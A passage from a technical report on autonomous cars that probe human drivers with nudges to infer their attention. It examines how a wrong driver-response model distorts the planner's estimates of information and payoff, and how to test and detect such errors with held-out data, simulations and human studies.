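The lost bits and the lost payoff come from different reactions. Nearly all of the 0.25 bits of divergence comes from drivers who don't brake, since a belief of 0.11 is far from the correct 0.38. But the robot waits at either belief, so this error doesn't reduce the payoff. The smaller error after a brake, a belief of 0.82 instead of 0.71, makes the robot merge when it should wait. Designers deciding which parts of the model need to be accurate should therefore look first at reactions that leave the belief close to a decision threshold.

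### Which errors inflate a probe and which deflate it

The next table shows the same calculation for other mistakes. In the two rows about β, drivers have the same rewards as in the earlier β table, and the true β is 1. In the other rows, distracted drivers brake after 20% of nudges.

| Robot's mistake | Predicted gain (bits) | True information (bits) | Realised gain (bits) | Predicted value | Realised value |
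|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes β = 4 | 0.93 | 0.30 | −0.48 | 4.73 | 0.37 |
| Assumes β = 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Expects attentive drivers to follow (90% brake), but they insist on going first (10% brake) | 0.40 | 0.01 | −0.75 | 1.50 | −2.50 |
| Expects attentive drivers to go first (10% brake), but they yield (90% brake) | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When the assumed β is too high, the planner overvalues the nudge and updates too strongly on the driver's response. If an attentive driver fails to brake once, its probability that the driver is attentive drops to 0.0003. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The nudge still has a small positive value here because merging after a brake happens to be the right decision. But if nudging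 carries a 0.5-point penalty, the planner will still nudge and do worse than if it hadn't.

If the planner's β is too low, the robot moves its belief in the right direction but not far enough, so it gets about half of the available information and never becomes confident enough to merge. A low β makes some probes look worse and others look better. The hard cut-in gives 0.14 bits if β is 1 but 0.01 if β is 4, so a planner that assumes 1 when the truth is 4 will overvalue it.

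Fitting β to data can partly make up for other errors in the model. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a fitted β improved inference about short-sighted people, even though the noisily rational model was wrong for them. It didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

The robot models the human driver as a follower, but some attentive drivers insist on going first. These drivers brake less often than distracted ones, so a failure to brake is weak evidence of attention, but the robot treats it as strong evidence of distraction.

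The last row of the table shows the reverse case, in which the robot assumes the wrong equilibrium. It assumes attentive drivers expect it to wait, so it assigns almost no value to nudging. If it nudged anyway and the driver braked, its belief that the driver is attentive would fall to 0.33 when it should rise to 0.82.

**A missing hypothesis.** The log score is no use for a type that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot gives that type zero probability and the score is minus infinity. The task payoff still works, and it shows that an omission is dangerous when the missing type reacts to the probe like the type for which the robot's plan succeeds. Suppose 40% of drivers are attentive, 40% are distracted and 20% are nervous. Nervous drivers brake after 90% of nudges but then speed up and close the gap, so merging in front of them has a payoff of −30. The robot mistakes them for attentive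 drivers, and its plan of merging after a brake is worth 3.6 − 2.4 − 5.4 = −4.2. If the missing 20% instead braked after only 10% of nudges, the robot would mistake them for distracted drivers and the plan would still be worth 0.6.

A probe can change the hidden state it measures. Suppose a nudge makes half of all distracted drivers look up, too late to affect their first reaction but in time to see a merge. Merging after a brake is then worth 0.50 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 3.5, while a model that holds attention fixed predicts 1.5. The fixed model undervalues the nudge because the robot needs the driver's attention at the moment of the merge. If the robot were trying to learn a lasting trait, such as how attentive someone usually is, the same change would make it overconfident after a second brake.

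People's responses can also change between encounters. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes a simulated person whose strategy carries over from one encounter to the next. The person becomes cautious when unsure what the robot will do, and switches abruptly to an aggressive strategy once the robot has been predictable for several steps. The simulation follows earlier findings that people exploit predictable behaviour. If real drivers do this, regular commuters will learn to ignore a robot that always backs off when a nudge fails, and a model fitted to first encounters will overestimate the value of later nudges.

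### Why the best-looking probe tends to be overvalued

A planner compares many possible probes and carries out the one with the highest score. A probe can score highly because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, so the chosen probe is more likely to be overvalued than one picked at random.

Suppose the car could also switch on its indicator. Attentive drivers respond by making room 80% of the time and distracted drivers 20%, and the planner has both rates right. The indicator gives 0.28 bits and has a value of 1.0. The planner prefers the nudge because it expects the nudge to give 0.40 bits and have a value of 1.5. But attentive drivers brake for the nudge only half the time, so the planner gets −0.18 bits and a value of −0.5. The planner's only wrong estimate was how often nudged attentive drivers brake, and it chose the one action that depended on that estimate.

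Random errors have the same effect even if they average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. In their example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

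The planner tends to overestimate its chosen probe by more when it has more options. With ten equally informative probes and independent errors of 0.1 bits, the overestimate would be about 0.15 bits on average. An optimiser that searches thousands of trajectories has far more chances to pick one it overestimates, but similar trajectories have similar errors, so its effective number of options is smaller than the number it searches.

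Collecting more data reduces random errors but not errors from misspecification. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examine policies that are both chosen and evaluated with fitted models. They construct an example in which the estimated benefit can be arbitrarily larger than the real one, even though the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, the treatments are randomised, and the policy is chosen and evaluated on separate samples. Separate samples don't help when both fitted models have the same structural flaw.

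They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, and set up the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Refugee placement has little in common with merging, but a planner's forecast for its chosen nudge is the same kind of evaluation, so a designer shouldn't report that forecast as the nudge's benefit.

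A model can be accurate on recorded traffic and still make this kind of error, because the moments a probing planner seeks out may be rare in the recordings. If nudges make up 1% of the recorded moments, being wrong by 40 percentage points about how attentive drivers react to them adds at most 0.4 points to the model's average error.

### Growing confident in the least bad hypothesis

Repeating a probe averages out chance reactions, but it can make the effect of a wrong model worse. If an attentive driver in the main example brakes after 5 of 10 nudges, the robot's belief that the driver is attentive falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the driver brakes after 10 of 20 nudges, it falls to 0.003.

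Neither hypothesis predicts the true braking rate of 50%, so Bayes' rule favours the one that is less wrong. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true rate is 0.74 bits per nudge for the "attentive" prediction of 90%, and 0.32 bits for the "distracted" prediction of 20%. Each nudge therefore adds, on average, 0.42 bits of evidence for "distracted". In the long run, the robot will classify anyone who brakes less than 58% of the time as distracted, with growing certainty.

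The outcome is different if the 50% is an average of two fixed groups, one that brakes after 90% of nudges and one that brakes after 10%. After repeated nudges, the robot then classifies the first group correctly but becomes certain that the second is distracted.

The least bad hypothesis can also depend on which probe the robot uses. With β = 1, the model predicts that an attentive driver brakes after 88% of nudges and nearly 100% of hard cut-ins, while a distracted driver brakes after 27% of nudges and 73% of hard cut-ins. If a driver actually brakes after 50% of nudges and 95% of hard cut-ins, a robot that only nudges would eventually become certain that the driver is distracted, while a robot that only cuts in would eventually become certain that the same driver is attentive.

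Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general theory of this feedback for economic agents. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent's strategy is optimal given its belief, and the belief contains only the hypotheses that come closest to the truth on the data the strategy generates. If the behaviour of agents with wrong models converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. A robot doesn't interact with one driver long enough to reach it, but a fleet of cars that keeps refitting a wrong model to its own logs might.

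### Probes that the robot never tries

When a planner overvalues a nudge, the robot carries it out and gets evidence against the model. An undervalued nudge produces no such evidence because the robot doesn't try it. For example, a planner that assumes β = 0.25 never nudges. If both types of driver brake 10% of the time when the car stays in its lane, as the model predicts, the car can drive for years without observing anything that contradicts its β.

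Catanach and Das propose measuring how well an experiment can expose a wrong model by the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the real ones. In the main example, drivers brake after 35% of nudges instead of the predicted 55%, so each nudge of a new driver gives 0.12 bits of evidence that the model is wrong, while staying in lane gives none.

Overvaluing a probe can also lead a planner to undervalue it later. Suppose a fleet keeps its assumed braking rates of 90% for attentive drivers and 20% for inattentive ones, but re-estimates the share of drivers who are attentive. Because only 35% of drivers brake, it lowers that share from the correct 50% to 21%. The model now predicts the overall braking rate correctly. But seeing a driver brake raises the estimated probability that the driver is attentive to only 0.55, so a planner that considers one probe at a time stops nudging.

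Giving up the nudge loses nothing because the nudge had no value. But the wrong share also makes the planner undervalue the indicator, which the model describes correctly. If a driver makes room after the indicator comes on, the belief in "attentive" rises only to 0.52, so the planner never merges and gives the indicator a value of 0 instead of 1. Once the planner abandons both probes, the fleet collects no more data that could correct the share.

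Economists have long known that a rational agent can end up with false beliefs when experiments are costly. Esponda and Pouzo add that if the agent's model is wrong, its beliefs can stay false even if it never stops experimenting. Occasional random probes therefore solve only part of a robot's problem. They reveal human reactions the robot would otherwise not see, but the robot will still fit the wrong model to them.

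### What experimental-design theory says

Statisticians have found the same weakness in experiments designed with wrong models. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) point out that expected information gain uses the likelihood both to predict an experiment's outcome and to interpret it. An experiment can therefore look highly informative but not provide the expected information.

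A robot that forecasts reactions with the wrong model but interprets them with the correct one will choose probes that yield less information than it expects, but on average it will not lose information by observing the results. In the main example, it would expect to gain 0.40 bits and would gain 0.07. The loss of 0.18 bits occurs only if the robot also interprets reactions with the wrong model.

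Correcting only the forecast may not help. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) recommends running a few preliminary experiments and calculating the information gained from real measurements instead of predicted ones. The paper reports that this method selected informative designs despite an inaccurate model. For the nudge, however, the calculation would give 0.43 bits, which is further from the truth than the original forecast, because it would still use the robot's wrong belief after each reaction.

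Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse how well a model predicts new cases after a learner has chosen its own training data. Let f\* be the true response, f̄ the best prediction that the model family allows, and f̂ the prediction the learner ends up with. The squared error is

(f̂ − f\*)² = (f̄ − f\*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)

averaged over the situations in which the learner will use the model. The first term comes from misspecification and no data can reduce it. The second comes from having limited or badly chosen data. The third is positive if the two errors go in the same direction, which Tang and colleagues call amplification, and negative if they offset each other.

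Suppose a driver brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the best model in the family predicts 1.7. If the robot's probes lead it to predict 1.9, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.16. If they lead it to predict 1.5, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0, although the robot's prediction is still 0.2 away from the best model's.

Tang and colleagues conclude that data should be informative, representative of the situations where the model will be used, and de-amplifying. Standard information gain rewards only the first. Their upper limit on the error grows with the largest ratio of a situation's frequency in use to its frequency in the training data. If gentle merges make up 20% of a car's driving but 2% of its probes, that ratio is at least 10. A car that learns about drivers mainly from hard cut-ins may therefore be bad at predicting their reactions to a gentle merge.

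The analysis is about predicting reactions, but a robot usually probes to identify θ. The limit also applies to a dataset of many independent samples, not to two or three nudges. In experiments with wrong models, choosing data by all three criteria worked better than using informativeness alone. Other robust methods change the belief update as well as the choice of data. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that its method tends to outperform standard design when the model is wrong.

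### Wrong human models in reward inference

Most of the direct evidence about wrong models of people comes from reward inference, in which a robot works out what someone wants by watching them. These studies mainly use passive data, so the robot's model affects how it interprets the behaviour but not which behaviour it sees.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. They measured inference by log loss, the negative of the log score. Treating a biased person as noisily rational sometimes gave a higher loss than keeping the starting belief, which means a negative realised gain. The same can happen after a probe, because the identity above holds for any robot action.

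With the correct model, the biases often helped. In small random decision problems, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting at which the person's behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whatever speed they prefer, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like to go fast and stays in lane if they don't. A probe could exploit this difference, but only if the robot knew about the bias. A rough idea of the bias may be enough, because a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the noisily rational model.

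Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how large the error in the inferred reward can be if the model of the person is only slightly wrong. They first show that, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, the error can be very large even if the person's behaviour diverges from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state. This can happen even when the person's most likely actions are exactly those in the data. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the observed actions, so the hypothetical person is more like an adversary than a plausible human.

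The second result is more encouraging:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ D_KL(π\* ‖ π̃) ]

Here θ̃ and θ\* are the inferred and true reward parameters, and π̃ and π\* are the assumed and true policies. The divergence on the right is averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the human model is worthwhile even if it stays imperfect. In Hong and colleagues' experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one with real human demonstrations, small model errors did not lead to large reward errors.

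The limit requires that once a stronger preference has made an action less likely, an even stronger one never makes it more likely again. Drivers could violate this limit. A driver with little concern about a collision may speed up, a more concerned driver may brake, and a very concerned driver may speed up to get clear.

The limit is also less reassuring for a probing robot, because the divergence is averaged over the states in the demonstrations. If attentive drivers brake after 50% of nudges instead of the 90% that the model predicts, the divergence is 0.74 bits after a nudge. In recordings where 1% of the moments are nudges of attentive drivers and the model is otherwise perfect, the average is less than 0.01 bits. A designer who wants to use the limit for a probing robot has to measure the divergence in the situations that the robot's probes create. The planner has no information about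 where its model is wrong, but it still favours situations in which the errors make a probe look good.

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they never notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes they saw both packets infers that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts.

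Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in grid worlds. The robot tended to become overconfident when it left out options the person had, and underconfident when it imagined options the person lacked. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and the robot was equally likely to mistake either set for the other, the errors cancelled out on average. The worst results came when each set contained options missing from the other and the best option was only in the robot's set. In the extreme case, the robot concluded the opposite of the truth.

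A robot can easily make the same mistake with a nudge. An attentive driver may be unable to brake safely because a lorry is close behind, and a robot that assumes they can brake will infer that they are distracted. Including the lorry in the situation x would fix this. Unlike watching, a probe also changes the person's options. A sudden cut-in may leave the driver no option but to brake, while a slow drift leaves time to change lanes. The cancellation result is little help here, because a planner doesn't choose its probes to make opposite errors equally likely.

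The closest study to probing is Ghosal and colleagues' experiment on active learning, in which the robot chose whether to ask a person for a demonstration, a comparison or a decision about when to stop it. They corrected β separately for choosing the question and for interpreting the answer. When people were much more reliable at comparisons than the default β implied, using the right β to choose questions mattered a great deal, because the robot had been undervaluing its best question. When the default was too high for every kind of feedback, the right β mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped particularly when the robot chose its own questions. These participants knew that the robot was asking them something, whereas a driver who sees a car drifting towards their lane may not realise that it is testing their response.

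## Testing the response model and the planner before use

A planner's own forecasts can't reveal the errors described in the previous section, so the designer needs outside evidence before the car nudges anyone on a public road. Testing starts with recorded reactions because they are the easiest evidence to get, then moves on to simulation and finally to people.

### Predictions on held-out probes

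The first test compares the model's predictions with held-out reactions to probes from drivers whose hidden state the designer knows. Suppose a trial gives 100 of 200 drivers a phone task and nudges each driver once. The model predicts the usual braking rates of 0.9 and 0.2. The log score is the average base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to each driver's actual reaction. The last column shows the score for predicting 0.55 for everyone.

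| Drivers | Predicted braking rate | Observed braking rate | Model's log score (bits) | Log score ignoring driver type (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.90 | 0.70 | −1.10 | −0.95 |
| Distracted | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.04 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.55 | −1.11 | −0.99 |

If a test pooled the drivers, the predicted braking rate would match the observed rate exactly. But the model is off by 20 percentage points for each type of driver, in opposite directions. The two types' braking rates differ by 30 percentage points, not the predicted 70, so a nudge gives 0.07 bits of information instead of 0.40.

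The bottom row also gives the realised gain of the nudge, −1.11 − (−0.99) = −0.12 bits. Bayes' rule multiplies the robot's belief in a type by the probability of the reaction for that type, divided by the reaction's average probability over all types. The difference between the two log scores is therefore the average change in the robot's log score for the driver's type. A designer can calculate this from recordings without running the planner.

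A real model's predictions vary with speed and distance, so the designer should also check calibration. When the model predicted that an attentive driver would brake after a nudge with probability near 0.8, the driver should have braked about 80% of the time. The designer needs to run the same check for distracted drivers, and for both types when the car stays in its lane.

With 100 drivers of each type, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in braking rates runs from 0.17 to 0.43, which rules out the predicted 0.70. With 10 drivers of each type and the same observed rates, the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.72. That includes 0.70, so the test would not reject the wrong model.

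*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) recommends holding out interaction policies as well as participants when testing a model. Feng is writing about cars that talk to their own drivers, but the advice also suits probing. A model fitted to slow drifts towards the lane should also be tested on reactions to a different kind of nudge, since a planner that optimises its probes will probably produce some that nobody recorded. If the model fails only because its probabilities are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. If its inputs already capture what is different about the new probes, refitting may work. Feng would add interaction history as an input only when it explains differences that the existing inputs miss.

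For continuous steering and braking, the average distance between predicted and actual paths can be misleading. A predicted path can lie close to the real one and still run into a car in the next lane, as Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) point out in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They first check whether the model chooses the right manoeuvre, then compare timing and safety margins. For a nudge, that means checking whether the model correctly predicts braking, speeding up or changing lanes before checking how hard or how soon the driver responds.

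They applied this procedure to the reward-based driver model from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, using drone recordings of German motorways. The fit failed for 2,302 of 5,581 lane changes. They tested each of the 3,279 fitted models in the situation it was fitted to and gave it the exact future paths of the surrounding cars. The human drivers had all changed lanes, but the models did so in 40.2% of cases, stayed behind the car in front in 18.1%, crashed in 26.7% and left the road in 15.0%. The models that changed lanes left smaller safety margins than people did.

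Many of the crashes happened because the reward penalised closeness to other cars by distance alone. A person moving into a busy lane therefore looked like someone who hardly minded collisions, and the fitted model stayed in its lane and hit the car ahead. The test was harsh in some ways, since each model learned from a single lane change and planned only 0.2 seconds ahead. It also involved no probes, but a model that can't reproduce the lane change it learned from is unlikely to predict how that driver would react to a nudge.

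### What knowing the driver could be worth

Before building a probing planner, a designer can calculate the most that any probe could add. In the merging example, a robot that knew the driver's type would merge in front of attentive drivers and wait for distracted ones, for an average payoff of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Without that knowledge, it waits and gets 0. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 5 points, and the nudge adds 1.5, less than a third of that. If 95% of drivers were attentive, merging straight away would have an average payoff of 8, and perfect knowledge would raise it to 9.5, so no probe with a penalty above 1.5 could be worthwhile for the information alone.

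Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, measured upper and lower bounds on performance for a simulated car crossing a four-lane freeway. The upper bound came from a planner that was given every driver's hidden parameters, and the lower bound from one that treated every driver as normal. When both planners averaged 0.5 hard brakes per run, the first reached the far lane 9.0 seconds sooner, a 50% reduction. When both averaged 10 seconds to cross, the first caused 0.40 fewer hard brakes, also a 50% reduction.

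When the drivers' hidden parameters varied independently, the best learning planner closed about half of this gap. When the parameters were all functions of a single trait, aggressiveness, even a simple learner closed it completely. The cars spent most of their time near their preferred speeds, so those speeds were easy to observe, and in the second case a learner could infer all the other parameters from them.

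In their 2020 extension, Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran 5,000 simulations for each setting and added a second baseline that treated drivers' traits as random noise, redrawn at every step. The first baseline, which assumed that all drivers were normal, made the car reckless, while the second made it so cautious that it failed to reach the far lane in more than 80% of runs. A designer should include both, because a poor baseline makes knowledge of the hidden state look more valuable than it is.

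To evaluate probing, it is more useful to compare the all-knowing planner with one that learns passively. The 2020 study included a passive learner that planned as if each driver's parameters would be revealed after one step, so it had no reason to give anything up for information. The planner that could account for the value of information beat it only in some conditions. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to the task not requiring the planner to give anything up for information. Knowing the drivers' parameters helped a lot in these simulations, but probing to learn them often added little. The main exception was when the parameters varied independently, where even the best learner still performed significantly worse than the all-knowing planner.

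All of these bounds depend on the simulated drivers. Sunberg and Kochenderfer say the study's primary weakness is its driver model, a set of equations developed for large-scale traffic flow. They recommend starting with a broad belief about drivers, because in their tests performance fell when the simulated drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but not when the drivers varied less.

### Crossing the models

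That robustness test changed the drivers' parameters but kept the same equations. A harder test simulates people with a different family of response model from the one the planner uses.

The table below does this for a single nudge, using an illustrative version of each family. The noisily rational people brake at rates of 0.88 if attentive and 0.27 if distracted. The followers err 5% of the time, so their rates are 0.95 and 0.05. The equilibrium rates are 0.50 and 0.20, because half the attentive drivers expect the robot to wait. The learned predictor has the rates from the held-out test, 0.70 and 0.40. Each cell gives the realised gain in bits.

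| Planner's response model | Noisily rational people | Followers | Equilibrium people | People from the learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 0.30 | 0.59 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Leader-follower | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Equilibrium | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Learned predictor | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The highest number in each column is on the diagonal, where the planner's model matches the simulated people. This has to happen whenever the starting belief is correct, because a matching model gives every reaction its true probability. A study that draws its simulated people from the planner's own model therefore reports only the best result in the column, which can show that the optimiser works but not that the response model is accurate.

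Each row shows how a planner's results change with people it wasn't designed for. The leader-follower planner has both the best and the worst results in the table. Comparing the diagonal cells with each other is a mistake, because the difference between 0.71 and 0.07 only reflects how much easier followers are to read.

The planners in the bottom two rows have a payoff of 0 in every column because they are still not confident enough to merge after one brake. They would be the better choice on bits alone, since their bits are never negative. The top two merge after a brake, which gains 4.0 points with followers and about 0.4 with noisily rational people, but loses 0.5 with equilibrium people and 2.5 with people from the learned predictor. The choice therefore depends on which column is most like real drivers, and the held-out probes are the best evidence of which one is.

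In a full version of this test, the designer would fit all four families to the same recordings and keep the robot's reward, planning horizon, safety rules and starting positions the same throughout. Each planner should run with and without probing, since the difference is the benefit of the probe. At 500 runs per cell, the full test would take 16,000 simulations.

Published tests of this kind usually pair one response model with one kind of simulated human. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, gave their planner a noisily rational model but simulated the human driver with a standard car-following equation. The human's car followed the robot's at 20 m/s, although its driver preferred 25 m/s. After 50 seconds, the probing robot's best estimate of the preferred speed was 23.56 m/s. A passive robot settled on 19.86 m/s because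 it never gave the driver a chance to go faster. In a second scenario, the robots estimated the driver's preferred gap at 48 metres with probing and 109 without. The paper compares these estimates with an average of 42 metres in real traffic, but the simulated driver's settings imply 32 metres. Probing improved the estimates in both scenarios despite the wrong model, though each scenario tested only one kind of driver.

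The benefit can also shrink when the simulated people follow a different response model from the one the planner assumes. The planner built by Gadginmath and colleagues showed a smaller benefit when the simulator's own controllers drove the other cars.

### A comparison of five planners

In 2026, Wang and colleagues published one of the larger comparisons of probing planners, with 500 simulated runs per planner in each of two scenarios.

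| Planner | Success, merging | Success, intersection | Collisions, merging | Collisions, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planner | 94.6% | 93.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Sampling-based dual control, after Knaup and colleagues | 92.6% | 91.6% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Implicit dual control, after Hu and Fisac | 91.4% | 90.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Explicit probing, after Sadigh and colleagues | 86.6% | 84.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
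| Risk-aware, no hidden state | 85.6% | 82.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The lead over explicit probing, 8.0 points in merging and 8.8 at intersections, is too large to be chance, but the lead over the next-best method could be chance. With 500 independent runs each, the 2.0-point difference in merging has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the collision counts differ by one. The next-best method also finished sooner in both scenarios, taking 5.5 seconds per merge against 6.0.

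The simulated drivers are the least documented part of the study. The paper reports random starting positions and speed ranges of 8 to 12 m/s in merging and 5 to 8 m/s at intersections, but it doesn't give the equation that turns a driver's θ into acceleration or the distribution of θ in the comparison. Readers therefore can't tell whether the drivers came from the new planner's own response model, which would put its results on the diagonal.

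Wang and colleagues also reimplemented all four rival methods and adapted them to the shared test. They changed the human-response model in the implicit planner but otherwise followed its original code. They tuned three of the methods on separate validation runs but ran the closest rival with the settings from its original paper, which may have hurt its performance.

The explicit-probing baseline may have hardly probed. In the merging scenario, its control effort was less than a tenth of the new planner's. Its clarity, a measure of certainty equal to 1 / (1 + belief variance), averaged 0.616 in both scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.000. If the robot had been adapting its probes to different drivers, clarity should have varied from run to run.

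The study compares whole planners, which differ in their safety rules and optimisers as well as in how they model people. For example, the new planner's safety margin widens when its belief is uncertain. In a separate set of 2,880 runs, a version that kept the probing but lost this adaptive margin succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 92.9% for the full planner. Both versions used the same response model, yet the 4.7-point difference between them is more than half the size of the full planner's lead over explicit probing. The comparison is good evidence that the complete system works in its simulator, but it can't show which response model a designer should choose.

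### Tests with people

A planner that passes every simulated test can still be unpleasant to share a road with. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) proposes measuring how safe people feel, how they perceive the car's behaviour and how much effort the encounter takes, as well as how well the car performs.

One study tested a version of the controller that Sadigh and colleagues developed. Twenty people drove in pairs in a virtual-reality simulator, for 40 merges each. They believed they were always meeting each other, but half the time the other car was automated. Judged by its driving alone, the controller did nearly as well as a human. About 3% of its merges ended in a collision, compared with 1% between humans, a difference that was not statistically significant.

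The other measures were unfavourable to it. Drivers spent longer watching the automated car and felt safe less often afterwards. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as unpredictable or aggressive. All 13 said they had changed how they drove in response: five took the initiative, seven became more cautious and one changed only slightly.

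After a few encounters, the same nudge could make one driver speed up and another hang back, so a trial of a response model should record the order of encounters and compare each person's first reactions with their last. It should also vary whether people know that the car is automated. Scarì and colleagues cite several studies in which people followed automated cars more closely or accepted shorter gaps, often because they assumed the cars were predictable, so a model fitted to reactions to unmarked cars may not hold for a clearly labelled robotaxi.

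To measure discomfort, a designer could adapt the questionnaire in *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), a study of 32 people interacting with a robot. It asks whether the robot interrupted unnecessarily, invaded personal space, stepped in at inappropriate moments and respected the person's autonomy. When people can control the probing, their choices are also evidence. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), people operating a robot could press a button to switch it to a control mode that would help it work out their goal. The researchers explained this purpose beforehand and counted the button presses. A driver in the next lane can't control the probing this way, so a driving study has to ask about discomfort directly.

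The number of participants depends on the question. These estimates allow an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, except for the one about misclassification:

- Detecting a moderate difference in discomfort, half a standard deviation, takes about 34 people if each person meets both the probing and the non-probing car.
- Showing with 95% confidence that the robot misclassifies fewer than 5% of drivers takes 59 drivers without a single error.
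- Telling a 3% collision rate from a 1% rate takes about 760 independent encounters with each kind of car.

Repeated encounters with the same person give less information than encounters with different people. If the correlation between one person's reactions is 0.3, 10 encounters with each of 20 people give about as much information as 54 independent ones. Most studies have been smaller than this. The human-driver studies that Scarì and colleagues review include three with 8, 20 and 24 participants, and in the largest each person met the controller only three times.

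There is still very little evidence on how people feel about being probed. The 2016 driving study didn't measure this. The virtual-reality study compared an automated car with human drivers, so it can't separate the effect of probing from that of jerky driving. The crowd study in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* recorded a few complaints but had no version without probing for comparison. Its researchers acknowledge a trade-off between gathering information and people's comfort, and tuned the robot to be less aggressive. A better study would run the same planner with probing off and at several strengths, and report accuracy and discomfort for each.

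The choice of participants also matters. A computer-game version of the crowd study included autistic participants, and the robot's estimates of their internal states differed from those for neurotypical participants. The response model included no data from autistic people, so the difference could reflect a real difference in personality or an error in the model. Most participants in the virtual-reality study were students and researchers at one technical university, with an average age of about 26. Older and less experienced drivers may react to a nudge later or differently, and a response model never tested on them could misclassify their slowness as distraction.

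## Detecting a wrong model during the interaction and limiting the harm

A response model that passed every test can still be wrong about a driver unlike anyone in the tests. The robot's only evidence of this is how that driver reacts, and it usually sees just a few reactions.

### A surprise test for the merging car

The clearest sign of a wrong model is behaviour that is improbable under every hypothesis. In the merging example, attentive drivers brake after 90% of nudges and distracted drivers ignore 80% of them, so any single reaction is probable for one of the two types and the test needs a series of nudges. For each type, the robot calculates the probability of a braking count at least as unusual as the one observed. It raises an alarm if that probability is below 5% for both types.

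Suppose a driver brakes after 4 of 7 nudges. An attentive driver would brake 4 or fewer times with probability 0.026, and a distracted driver would brake 4 or more times with probability 0.033. Both probabilities are low, so the robot raises an alarm. But no result from six or fewer nudges can trigger this test, and a car is unlikely to nudge a stranger seven times. Even after 10 nudges, the test would detect only 45% of drivers who brake half the time.

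A fleet can detect a wrong model more reliably by pooling its encounters. Suppose attentive drivers actually brake after 50% of nudges, so that 35% of all drivers brake instead of the predicted 55%. If the fleet nudges 40 new drivers, the model predicts that 22 will brake, but only about 14 would. If the model were right, a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time.

The same count could mean that the model is right about both types but only 21% of drivers are attentive. A second nudge helps separate the two explanations. Of the drivers who braked once, 59% would brake again if only the assumed share of attentive drivers were wrong, but 41% would if attentive drivers brake half the time. Nudging about 50 of these drivers again gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The check would miss the error if the 50% were an average of some attentive drivers who nearly always brake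 and others who hardly ever do, because then 64% would brake again.

A low rate of second brakes shows that the robot became too confident after the first one. Its belief can also swing too much. If the model is right, the sum of the squared changes in the belief b equals, on average, the fall in b(1 − b). A brake followed by no brake moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.82 and then to 0.36. The squared changes total 0.31, but b(1 − b) falls by only 0.02. One such case is not surprising, because the model predicts mixed reactions from a quarter of drivers. If the squared changes still exceed the fall when averaged over many drivers, the robot is changing its belief too much after each reaction.

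The third sign is that probes keep being less useful than the planner predicted. Outcomes are a better measure of this than entropy, which can fall just as quickly when the model is wrong. In this example, the model predicts that 18% of merges after a brake will be in front of a distracted driver, but the true figure is 29%. The fleet has to make bad merges to collect this evidence, so it makes sense to rely on the reaction tests first.

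### Estimating β online

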